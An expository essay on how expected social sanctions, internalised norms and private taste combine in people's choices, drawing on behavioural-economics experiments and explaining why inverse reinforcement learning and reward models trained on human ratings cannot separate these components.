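# Preferences shaped by social sanction and what they mean for preference learning

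## Preferences, social norms and learning from choices

Preference learning means estimating what people want from what they choose, do or say, usually so that an AI system can act on the estimate. When people expect others to respond to their behavior with praise, gossip, shunning or fines, they take that into account before acting. Their choices therefore reflect both their tastes and their predictions of how others would react.

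A resident of a quiet street would like to drum at night. On an arbitrary scale, drumming would be worth 10 more to the resident than an evening of silence. But the neighbours would respond by shunning the resident, who expects that to be a loss of 15. The resident therefore doesn't drum, and an observer who logs the noise on the street records silence every night. What should the observer conclude about the resident's preferences?

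"Silence" is a defensible answer. The resident does choose it, all things considered, and it will still predict what the resident does at night as long as the neighbours don't change. But a friend who soundproofed the spare room would help the resident a lot, and the log contains no evidence of that. It contains no shunning either, because the threat of being shunned is enough to keep the resident quiet.

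### What people choose, what they say and what others enforce

A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers that a person wants from what the person chooses. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest rule, which is to count X as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The entry also gives an example of how manners complicate this rule. A dinner guest named Erna can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. When the basket also contains an orange, she takes the apple. Under the rule, her first choice implies that nothing is at least as good as the apple, and her second implies that the apple is at least as good as nothing, so she must be indifferent between them. A more natural reading is that she likes apples but doesn't want to take the last piece of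 fruit.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want in a survey, a rating or a conversation. Observers can treat such answers as one more kind of behaviour or as reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind. The second reading needs some care on the drummer's street, because the resident may well claim to love quiet nights if a neighbour asks. The economist Timur Kuran would call this preference falsification.

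A *social norm* is a rule of conduct that people in a group expect one another to follow and enforce. A *sanction* is any response by others that rewards or punishes conduct, from praise and gossip to exclusion and fines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes social sanctions as maintaining the regular patterns of behavior that norms produce. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) is more cautious about this link. It cites older studies of norms that carry no sanction, and notes that people often conform in complete anonymity, when fear of getting caught can hardly be their motive.

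One explanation of anonymous conformity is the *internalised norm*, which a person follows for its own sake even when they expect no sanction. In the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account, socialisation from infancy onwards makes the norm part of a person's own motives, so that the prospect of breaking it brings guilt or shame. How much this explains is in dispute. People's beliefs about what they ought to do often predict their behaviour poorly, and often less well than their beliefs about what *others* think they ought to do. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which builds on this second kind of belief, people prefer to conform provided they expect others to conform and to approve of conforming. Such a preference depends on other people's expectations but not necessarily on a penalty, so it falls somewhere between conscience and fear.

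### Splitting a preference into parts

With those terms in hand, the value of an option x to a person, compared with some baseline, comes to

U(x) = v(x) + m(x) - q(x)s(x)

Here v is *private taste*, how much the person values the option apart from norms and sanctions. The pull of internalised norms is m, which is positive for what they recommend and negative for what they forbid. Where enforcement produced the norm, m is also what economists such as Samuel Bowles call an endogenous preference, one shaped by the person's institutions and social setting. The last term is the *expected sanction*, where q is the person's estimate of the chance of incurring the sanction and s is how bad it would be for them. For praise and other rewards, s is negative.

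For the drummer, with silence as the baseline, v = 10. The drummer has no scruple about noise, so m = 0. The product qs is 15, which could mean a certain loss of 15 or an even chance of losing 30. The total is 10 + 0 - 15 = -5, so the drummer stays quiet.

Other residents could arrive at the same total by other routes:

| Resident | v | m | qs | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys drumming, fears the neighbours | 10 | 0 | 15 | -5 |
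| Enjoys drumming, thinks night noise is wrong | 10 | -15 | 0 | -5 |
| Finds drumming a chore | -5 | 0 | 0 | -5 |

All of them are equally firm about keeping quiet, but if the neighbours moved out, only the first would start drumming.

Economists have used splits like this for decades. Akerlof (1980), in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*, argued that customs that leave the individual worse off can survive if people who disobey them lose reputation. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, restate his utility function with three terms: a material payoff, discomfort from breaking a norm the person believes in, and a loss of reputation from breaking the norm, in proportion to how many others support it. These terms correspond fairly well to v, m and qs, though private taste covers more than material payoff. In Akerlof's model,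 some people obey a norm they personally reject, as the drummer does.

*Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) divides the total differently, into five terms: payoff, personal norm, expected disapproval or punishment by peers, pressure from an external authority, and the loss of utility from acting differently from everyone else even if nobody disapproves. In the formula above, pressure from an authority belongs in qs. The loss from acting differently has no separate term, so it falls into v by the definition of private taste. This is slightly awkward because the loss depends on what others do.

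Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, use only two terms, wealth and a moral payoff. The moral payoff depends on the harm to others, the strength of the social norm and how closely others are watching. Their example is an out-of-town diner who tips in a restaurant they will never visit again. The diner tips even when eating alone, and probably tips more in front of business clients or on a first date. In the terms used here, the solitary tip is mostly m and the extra money on the date is mostly qs. Levitt and List keep both in one moral term because they want to know how behaviour differs inside and outside the laboratory, and for that they need only the total response to scrutiny.

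The additive form is a simplification. Levitt and List expect the parts to interact, with scrutiny raising the moral penalty for breaking a given norm, in which case subtraction would not cleanly isolate m. A more basic objection comes from some psychologists' view that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, influenced by context and framing, rather than assembling it from existing parts. If they are right, "the resident's private taste for drumming" may have no exact value. The split is still useful in the drummer's case, because the resident could say quite readily what they would choose if nobody minded.

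### Learning a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as possible, where the reward is a number that scores what the system does in each situation. In chess, the designer can write the reward down: 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows exactly what the reward should be. *Inverse* reinforcement learning avoids the need to write it by hand. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the method's goal as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions. A designer can then train a system to score well on the recovered reward, including in situations that the demonstrations never covered.

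Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to infer a reward function from behaviour. The learner starts with a reward function that has adjustable weights, predicts how someone maximising that reward would behave, and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. The largest published application they know of uses Google Maps. From 110 million trips, engineers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, which reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A driver who avoids a street because its residents shout at through traffic produces the same kind of data as a driver who avoids it because of the hill.

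Real people don't choose with perfect consistency, so the learner needs a model of noisy choice. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common one in machine learning is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(βU(c)). With β at zero people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option ever more reliably. For two options and β = 1, the probability of choosing a over b is exp(U(a)) divided by exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(U(a)) gives

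P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(U(a) - U(b))))

For the drummer, this puts the chance of drumming on a given night at 1/(1 + exp(5)), or about 1 in 150. If the learner observes 150 nights, with drumming on one of them, the gap in reward that makes this record most probable is -log 149, or about -5. So the learner has recovered U, the total after the drummer has subtracted the shunning.

The noise in the standard model can't account for the neighbours' influence. Rawat and Rust show that the formula above follows if each option's value gets a random shock that the observer doesn't see, and the standard model draws those shocks from the same distribution for every option. The threat of shunning only ever counts against drumming, and a one-sided influence like that ends up in the estimated reward.

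A modeller could instead include the neighbours in the environment, so that drumming tonight makes them unfriendly tomorrow. The inferred reward for drumming itself might then be 10. But the modeller would have to know already that the neighbours react this way, or learn it from the only night in the log when they might have done so.

### Learning a reward from ratings

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps in training from human feedback. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about its answers, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers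 score highly with the reward model. In current practice, developers also train models on example answers and use reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human feedback mainly affects style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison. Each item i has a hidden strength p(i), and a judge prefers a to b with probability p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

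P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

which is the Boltzmann formula again, with the learned score r where U stood before. During training the developers adjust the model to minimise -log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. If the model gives the rejected answer the higher score, the loss is large and the adjustment pushes the two scores towards the right order. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction.

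Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that inverse reinforcement learning and training from human feedback both assume that people approximately maximise a single reward function. In both cases the data provide information only about the gap in score between options, which for a choice between drumming and silence is v + m - qs. Adding the same amount k to both v and qs leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A million nights of data, or a million ratings from people in the resident's position, would therefore fit a keen drummer under threat exactly as well as someone who finds drumming a chore. Even the total is hard to determine once choices have long-run consequences, since many reward functions can then explain the same behaviour. Lambert makes a related point about ratings: at best, a reward model compresses many dimensions of preference into one number.

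Fitting the total is enough for forecasting how noisy the street will be tomorrow, but using the score for other purposes can lead to three kinds of error. *Misattribution* is treating the effect of an expected sanction as private taste, or the reverse, as when the observer records that the resident dislikes drumming. *Double counting* is including one person's interest twice in a total, as when a planner adds the neighbours' wish for quiet to the resident's -5, which that wish has already lowered. *Use under different enforcement* is applying a score where the sanctions differ, as when a system trained on this street recommends silence to a drummer whose new neighbours wouldn't mind.

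## How the fear of a sanction changes a choice

The drummer's expected loss of 15 rests on several guesses about other people. Somebody has to hear the drums, and whoever hears them has to mind. The neighbour may then merely think less of the drummer, or may go further and stop saying hello. Let o be the chance that someone notices, j the chance that a person who notices disapproves, and p the chance that disapproval leads to a penalty. Let d be how much the disapproval hurts by itself and f how much the penalty hurts. Then q is o × j, s is d + p × f, and

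qs = o × j × (d + p × f)

With o = 0.75, j = 0.8, d = 5, p = 0.5 and f = 40, this comes to 0.6 × 25 = 15.

Several different changes could lead the drummer to play. Thicker walls that cut o to 0.25 would lower the expected sanction to 5, less than the 10 that drumming is worth. If the neighbours stopped shunning but still disapproved, the expected sanction would be 0.6 × 5 = 3. A fashion for night drumming would lower j. In each case, the drummer's private taste for drumming stays at 10. Because the probabilities are the drummer's own estimates, a resident who wrongly believes the street is strict will keep as quiet as one who correctly believes it.

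### Preferences that depend on what others expect

Bicchieri's account is largely about where such estimates come from. It holds that people prefer to conform to a rule if they expect others to conform and to approve of conforming. She calls the belief about what others do an empirical expectation, and the belief about what others think one ought to do a normative expectation. In a stronger version of the normative expectation, people also believe that others may punish a breach. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to conform to it under these conditions.

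Because the preference is conditional, the same person can keep quiet on one street and drum on the next without any change in taste. Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, as long as everyone would follow the rule if they expected others to. Someone who thinks night noise is wrong whatever the neighbours do or think has an unconditional preference, and Bicchieri would call that a moral rule rather than a social norm.

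The stronger version of the normative expectation corresponds to the penalty term, qs. The weaker version involves no penalty, so its effect looks like that of the conscience term, m, but it disappears when the expectations disappear. An observer who mistakes this effect for conscience will overestimate how often people stay quiet on a street where everyone drums.

### Paying to punish

Economists often study sanctions with a *public goods game*, in which each player does best by contributing nothing but the group does best if everyone contributes. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put participants into anonymous groups of four for ten periods. In each period, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each one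 contributed, while the group gained. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. Someone who kept all 20 while the other three contributed everything earned 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens.

In one condition the period ended there, while in the other participants then saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point, 4 for three points and 30 for ten. Three points would reduce the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 from cooperating.

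People who care only about their own earnings would never pay to punish someone they won't meet again. Fehr and Gächter therefore reshuffled the groups at random every period in some sessions. Participants still punished, and they punished more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. Without punishment, 53 to 75 percent of participants contributed nothing in the last period, whereas with punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment. In groups that could punish and stayed together for all ten periods, 82.5 percent of participants contributed every token in the last one. The same people played with and without punishment, so a difference in how much they liked cooperating can't explain the gap.

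Some of the people who enforce quiet on a street barely hear the noise themselves. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher used a *dictator game*, in which one participant divides some money and the recipient has to accept the result, to test whether bystanders would pay to punish too. The dictator had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a recipient who had none. A third participant, who had 50 points and no stake in the division, could reduce the dictator's earnings by 3 points for each point spent. Almost two-thirds of third parties punished unequal divisions. A dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average.

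That still left selfishness slightly profitable. For every 10 points a dictator held back, punishment took away 8.4, leaving a profit of 1.6. Dictators gave about 25 points on average, close to what they typically give when nobody can punish them. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, note that the deterrent may have been weak because there was only one third party. If two onlookers had each punished as much as the one did, the dictator would have lost 16.8 points for every 10 held back. When recipients could punish, they did so harshly enough that dictators earned the most by splitting equally.

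Fehr and Fischbacher also ran a version in which two players each chose whether to keep 10 points or pass them to the other, with the experimenter tripling any points passed. About 46 percent of third parties punished a player who kept the points when the partner had passed theirs, but only 21 percent punished when both players had kept their points. The third parties apparently enforced something like Bicchieri's conditional rule, under which failing to cooperate is a lesser offence if the other person also fails to. This affects the drummer's estimate of j, since the neighbours may object less to drumming on a street that is already noisy.

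### Paying to escape judgement

A recipient in an ordinary dictator game can't punish anyone, and the dictator is anonymous. If dictators still pay to keep the recipient from knowing what they did, then d, the dislike of disapproval itself, must be part of the reason.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students to divide $10 with another student. After the students had decided, but before the recipients had heard of the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered to let them take $9 and leave instead. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide. Nobody who cares only about the money, whether their own or the recipient's, should accept, because a selfish student would do better to keep all $10 and a kind one could keep $9 and still give away $1.

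Eleven of the 40 accepted. Two of them had planned to keep the whole $10, so they gave up a dollar only to stop the recipient from knowing. They valued 9 above 10 - s, so their s was more than $1. The other nine had planned to give something. Dana and colleagues then ran a private version in which any gift reached the recipient mixed in with payment for a different task, so the recipient would never hear of the game whether or not the dictator left. Only one dictator paid to leave. This makes it unlikely that the people who left the first game just wanted to escape a difficult decision.

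Dana and colleagues describe an older study by Gaertner that shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. A caller whose voice suggested that he was African American rang white Americans, claimed to have misdialled with his last dime and asked them to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. If they had mainly cared about the stranded motorist, they would have wanted to hear what he needed.

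People can also avoid learning how their choice affects someone else. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which a dictator chooses between $6 with $1 for the recipient and $5 for each of them. When dictators could see these payoffs, 78 percent chose the equal split, compared with 74 percent in the original. In the second version, an earlier coin flip had determined whether the recipient's payoffs were as above or swapped, so the $6 option might be best for both. Dictators could find out for free by opening one folder instead of another, but just over half chose not to look. When the interests conflicted, the share choosing the equal split fell to 22 percent, compared with 37 percent in the original. Larson and Capra's experiment had only 27 dictators, so its percentages are imprecise, but the fall appeared in both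 experiments.

In Larson and Capra's experiment, not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what, so no sanction could reach any particular dictator. It is therefore unclear what the dictators who didn't look were avoiding. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possibilities: expected damage to one's image, a changed view of what the norm requires, and expected guilt. It criticizes the original account for not separating excuses, feelings and norms, and for leaving open whether people were excusing themselves to others or to themselves. In the terms used here, damage to one's image belongs in d, guilt belongs in m, and a changed view of the norm is a change in normative expectations. The experiment is good evidence that the generous choices didn't all come from private taste, but it can't show how much of the rest came from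 fear of other people.

Some generosity doesn't seem to need an audience. Koch and Normann (2005), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared a standard game, in which experimenters couldn't link choices to people, with one in which recipients didn't know they were in an experiment. Giving was the same in both, though it should have been lower in the second if donors were worried about what recipients would think. The standard procedure may already have discouraged people who give for show, leaving only donors with other motives. In the exit experiment, too, 29 of the 40 dictators turned down the $9, and those who stayed gave $2.28 on average.

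Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, instead raised o as far as they could. They filmed people playing the dictator game in a shopping mall, with permission to show the recordings on the internet. Offers were higher than in other experiments, and a fair number of people gave everything away, though a fair number also kept everything. The comparison is loose because shoppers who agree to appear online may differ from other experimental participants, but the results suggest that some people mind looking selfish much more than others do.

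### Punishment outside the laboratory

Punishing someone is unusually easy in the laboratory. Participants choose from a price list, the computer carries out the decision, and the target never learns who was responsible. Fehr and Gächter, for example, told people only the total punishment they had received. A neighbour who complains about drumming has to do it in person or behind the drummer's back, and may start a feud. The probability of punishment, p, should therefore be lower in daily life than the experiments suggest. But the severity of the punishment, f, is probably much higher in daily life, because the laboratory stakes are small and nobody loses a friend there.

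Fehr and Gächter expect emotional punishment to matter more in real life, where people have words like "scab" for those who let the group down, than in their experiment, where the instructions referred neutrally to assigning points. They cite accounts of the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops, expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel. They also cite the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought with queue-jumpers and one queue-jumper was shot dead. These cases make it hard to argue that costly punishment happens only in the laboratory, but they are too extreme to show much about how often people will risk an argument with a neighbour over noise.

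The results may also depend on who the participants are. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with American undergraduates. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Rejecting an offer of zero costs the responder nothing and punishes the proposer, yet most of the villagers accepted such offers. They were also much less willing than the students to punish as third parties. The willingness to punish that experimenters find among students in Zurich or Atlanta is thus a poor guide to q and s elsewhere. It is safer to conclude from the student experiments that people respond strongly to a credible sanction than to reuse their estimates of its size.

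### The price of saying no at the door

Field experiments can estimate the monetary cost of a sanction in the settings where people face it. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-liked local children's hospital and others for an out-of-state centre that researches hurricanes. Willing and reluctant donors can't be told apart once they are at the door, so the experimenters looked at what households did beforehand. One group got no warning, a second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the time of the visit, and a third got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

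If people know that a fundraiser is coming, those who enjoy giving should try to be home, while those who give only because refusing is unpleasant should try to be out. Without a warning, about 41 percent of households opened the door. A plain flyer announcing the visit lowered this by about 4 percentage points, and adding an opt-out box lowered it by another 5 or 6. The plain flyer barely changed the share of households that gave, as would be expected if the eager donors who stayed home roughly offset the reluctant ones who avoided the visit. The box cut that share by about a third, and almost all the lost gifts were of $10 or less.

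To turn avoidance into dollars, let C be the discomfort of refusing in person. A household normally opens the door with probability h₀. After reading the flyer it can change this to h, but rearranging the day has a cost, which DellaVigna and colleagues take to be (h - h₀)²/(2η). The larger η is, the more easily people adjust. A household that would refuse if it opened the door chooses h to maximise

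-hC - (h - h₀)²/(2η)

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives -C - (h - h₀)/η = 0, or

h = h₀ - ηC

So the fall in door-opening equals η times C, the cost of refusing, and we can calculate C if we know η. To estimate η, the team also went door to door with surveys that paid $0, $5 or $10 and recorded how much more often people opened the door for higher pay. The estimate was 0.04, which means that a dollar at stake changes the chance of opening the door by 4 percentage points.

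The estimated C was $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the out-of-state centre. By the formula, a household that meant to refuse the hospital would be 15 percentage points less likely to answer (0.04 × 3.75 = 0.15). Only about 34 percent of households seem to have noticed and remembered the flyer, so the average fall would be about 5 points. Because some eager donors answered more often, a net fall of about 4 points is consistent with the estimate.

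The figure for the out-of-state centre is less certain. It implies a net fall of only about 1.5 points, but the measured fall was 3.7, with a wide margin of error. The full estimation also uses the sizes of gifts, particularly the cluster at exactly $10, and an assumed spread of altruism across households. Under other assumptions about that spread, the cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00. When the cost of refusing was fixed at zero, the model fitted the data far worse because it could not explain why anyone ticked the box.

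People who wanted to support the charity but disliked spending time with fundraisers could have read the flyer, stayed out of sight and given by post or online. One of the 7,668 households did so. This is strong evidence that few people wanted to help and were put off only by the doorstep conversation. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some donors enjoy giving only face to face, as DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge. The box might instead have made the charity look less reputable, but that should have reduced large gifts too.

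The campaigns lowered the average utility of the people they approached because most of them did not want to give. The team estimated that about 75 percent of households felt no altruism towards the hospital. About 41 percent of these opened the door, and refusing caused each of them discomfort equivalent to losing $3.75. Averaged over every household contacted, that is 0.75 × 0.41 × $3.75, or about $1.15. Donors' pleasure in giving offset very little of this. Overall, the hospital campaign left households worse off by an average of $1.10, and the campaign for the out-of-state centre by $0.44. The hospital was the better-liked charity, and its campaign did more harm because refusing it felt worse. After paying the fundraisers, the hospital campaign raised $0.24 per household, so each dollar raised would have needed to produce more than four dollars' worth of benefit to make up for the discomfort.

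Social pressure did more to enlarge gifts than to create them. In the model, each dollar given, up to $10, removes a tenth of the $3.75 penalty for refusing, so someone with no interest in the charity still does better by refusing. About 75 percent of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure. But someone who would happily have given $2 may give $5 under pressure, and only about half of the donors were glad of the visit on balance. A donation record doesn't show which donors were glad. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) describes the general problem that when choosing itself brings guilt, pride or anxiety, the usual inference from choice to welfare fails. The $5 gift is evidence that the donor preferred giving $5 to refusing at the door, but not that the donor wanted the visit.

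Offering the tick box cut the estimated loss for hospital households from $1.10 to $0.56. It also slightly raised the estimated net takings, because fundraisers could skip unwilling households and visit more homes in an hour.

### What recognition is worth

Sanctions include rewards, and some people would pay to have others see what they did. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) had people put a money value on public recognition of their own performance, in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Recognition improved behaviour in every experiment. High performers gained significantly from it (so s was negative), and low performers lost significantly (so s was positive).

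The effects of pride and shame need to be measured separately. In an invented example, a gym posts its members' attendance. The pride is worth $5 to each of ten regulars, and the shame is as bad as losing $5 for each of ten stragglers. The total pride and shame cancel out, but a straggler has a $10 incentive to move from the bottom of the list to the top. If the shame were as bad as losing $8, that incentive would rise to $13. Attendance figures alone would then make the harsher list look better, even though the members as a group would be $30 worse off before counting any benefit to their health.

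Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis on existing data from one of the experiments, in which classroom, laboratory and online participants performed a task that took real effort. The results proved robust, with two minor issues. The reanalysis checked the calculations but did not test whether new participants would value recognition in the same way.

### Why effective sanctions are rarely seen

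Counting how often people punish breaches of a norm is a poor way to measure its strength, because a strong threat leaves few breaches to punish. Suppose that the pleasure 100 residents would get from drumming is spread evenly between 0 and 20 units, and that being shunned would make each of them 20 units worse off. None of them thinks making noise is wrong, and all of them correctly judge the probability q that a drummer is shunned. A resident drums if the pleasure exceeds 20q, so a fraction 1 - q of the residents drum, and the neighbours shun a fraction q of the drummers.

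| Chance of shunning, q | Residents who drum | Cases of shunning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lax street and a very strict one each produce nine cases. At q = 1 there are none. Like the log from the drummer's street, the log then contains the restraint but not its cause.

The public goods games came close to the bottom row. When 82.5 percent of participants contributed everything in the last period, few were left to punish, and an observer who saw only that period might think they were unusually generous. Avoidance also hides sanctions. The Chicago households that stayed away from the door neither gave nor refused, so a fundraiser without a tick box could not tell them from people who were out.

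Fehr and Fischbacher had the same problem, since dictators rarely chose some of the possible divisions and so gave third parties few chances to react to them. They therefore asked the third parties in advance how much they would punish each division, then applied the answer that matched the dictator's choice. This method reveals threats that nobody has to carry out, though people may punish less when they calmly imagine an offence than when they are angry about a real one.

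They also asked recipients how much punishment they expected. For every 10 points that a dictator held back, recipients expected a fine of 9.9 points, while the actual fine was 8.4. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a silent street, though, a resident who overestimates how strict the neighbours are has little opportunity to find out, and may keep quiet long after the neighbours have stopped caring.

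## How enforced norms become tastes

A resident who has kept quiet for years to avoid being shunned may come to believe that drumming at night is wrong. The resident would then keep quiet even if the neighbours were away, because the main motive is now the pull of internalised norms (m in the formula) rather than the expected sanction (qs).

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, defines preferences as the reasons for behaviour that a person carries from one situation to another, so they include values, habits and addictions as well as tastes. If an institution changes only people's incentives, they will go back to their old ways when they leave it, whereas a change in their preferences will affect how they behave elsewhere too.

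Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, use their own diet to explain the difference between state-dependent and endogenous preferences. While living in Italy, they ate far more pasta than they had at home. They might just have been following local custom, in which case they would return to potatoes and arepas once they left. Their preferences would then be state-dependent, because only the situation had changed. But living in Italy might also have taught them to like pasta, in which case they would keep eating it in Santa Fe and Bogotá, and their preferences would be endogenous. A record of their meals in Italy could not distinguish between these two explanations.

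### How institutions change what people want

Bowles lists five channels through which institutions might shape preferences, and admits that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He writes about markets and other economic institutions, but most of the channels could also operate among neighbours on a street.

- **Framing.** People choose differently from the same options if the situation looks like a market. Hoffman and colleagues called an ultimatum game an "exchange" and let players earn the proposer's role in a quiz, and proposers offered less. This is only a change of situation. Bowles suggests that choices made under a frame might become habits that outlast it, but he knew of no evidence that they do.
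- **Motivation.** Rewarding people for an activity can make them like it less, apparently because they value feeling competent and self-determined.
- **The evolution of norms.** Institutions affect who meets whom, how often, and which sanctions they can use. A reputation for honesty is worth more among people who will deal with each other for years than among strangers who meet once.
- **Tasks.** What people do all day affects their values. Breer and Locke gave participants less than four hours of tasks and found changes in attitudes to quite unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society.
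- **Cultural transmission.** Institutions affect how people learn, through child-rearing, schooling and informal rules such as copying the majority.

Sanctions matter most for the evolution of norms, and copying the majority can then keep a norm alive after the sanctions have gone. Bowles has a simple model of this. Suppose that a share p of the population has trait x and everyone else has trait y. Trait x gains ground if

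ασ(p - k) + (1 - α)(b(x) - b(y)) > 0

The two traits have payoffs b(x) and b(y), and α is the weight of conformism relative to payoffs. The pull towards the majority has strength σ, and k is the share at which that pull favours neither trait.

On an imaginary street, residents either keep quiet on principle (x) or drum (y), with α = 0.5, σ = 40 and k = 0.5. Keeping quiet has a payoff of 0. Drumming has a payoff of 10, or 10 - 15 = -5 while the neighbours shun drummers. With these values, the principle spreads if more than 37.5 percent of residents hold it under shunning, or more than 75 percent without shunning. If the neighbours stop shunning drummers when 90 percent of residents are quiet on principle, the principle survives, although each of those residents now gives up 10 units of pleasure. If they stop at 60 percent, the principle dies out.

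Everyone in this example acts on their own trait, so all the quiet residents are sincere. On a real street, newcomers would also copy people who are quiet only because they are afraid, and could pick up a principle that those people don't hold.

Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, because it need not involve a decision. Sometimes mere exposure is enough. People also generalise from conduct that worked in one part of life, and they adjust their opinions to fit what they already do. The psychologist Leon Festinger illustrated the last of these with a factory worker promoted to foreman, who gives orders that clash with his old opinions and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen. A frustrated drummer might resolve a similar conflict by deciding that drumming is antisocial, which would lower m, or that it was never much fun, which would lower v, the private taste.

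### A readiness to learn norms

People may have evolved to learn norms easily. The anthropologists Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that people have a "norm psychology", a set of evolved capacities for learning, remembering, following and enforcing their community's rules. If ancestral groups punished rule-breakers, people who learned the local rules quickly would have been punished less.

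Young children seem to look for rules. In a 2016 experiment by the psychologist Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult perform a new action once, with no hint that it was the right thing to do. They then objected when someone else did it differently. Nobody had threatened them, so children can apparently internalize a norm without first expecting to be punished for breaking it.

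The economist Herbert Gintis argued in 2003 that evolution favours a general capacity to internalise norms because many of the norms that elders teach benefit the learner. A norm that helps the group but harms the learner can then spread through the same capacity.

### Taking the sanction away

If people internalise conduct that sanctions have made worthwhile, some of it should carry over to settings without sanctions. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested this in *Habits of Virtue* with 96 participants. In the first stage, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 4 units in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. In one version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another round. In the other, the defector earned 6 and the chance of another round was 1/8.

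The sanction in this game is that a betrayed partner may stop cooperating, and the defector then loses 3 units in every later round. When each round has a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, a pair can expect seven more rounds, so a defector gains 1 unit and risks losing 21. When the chance is 1/8, a defector gains 2 units and risks losing less than half a unit. As intended, most participants learned to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second.

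Everyone then played the same one-shot games with anonymous partners, where defecting had no later consequences. In the dictator game, participants who had learned to cooperate gave away 22.7 percent of their money, compared with 9.5 percent for those who had learned to defect. Earlier earnings don't explain the difference, because the experimenters had set the starting sums so that both groups finished the first stage with similar amounts.

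Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans to check whether the cooperators had merely come to expect kindness from the people around them and wanted to repay it. The recipients in this version had taken no part in the first stage, yet the gap remained, at 27.4 against 16.5 percent. The result doesn't completely exclude an effect of beliefs, but a change in the participants' own motives looks like the better explanation.

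The effect appeared mainly among people who gave at least one wrong answer to three short puzzles with tempting but incorrect solutions. Those who solved all three showed no clear effect. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the first stage changed people's habits, which careful thinkers could override. Such a habit is weaker than a conviction that night noise is wrong. The later games followed immediately, so they can't show whether the habit would last a week. And because everyone played one version or the other, the gap may come as much from people learning selfishness as from people learning generosity.

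In a second experiment, with 122 participants, those who had learned to cooperate were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards others. This result may be less robust, because in a later experiment with 516 people, playing under a central authority that punished free riders led to more giving afterwards but had no direct effect on willingness to punish.

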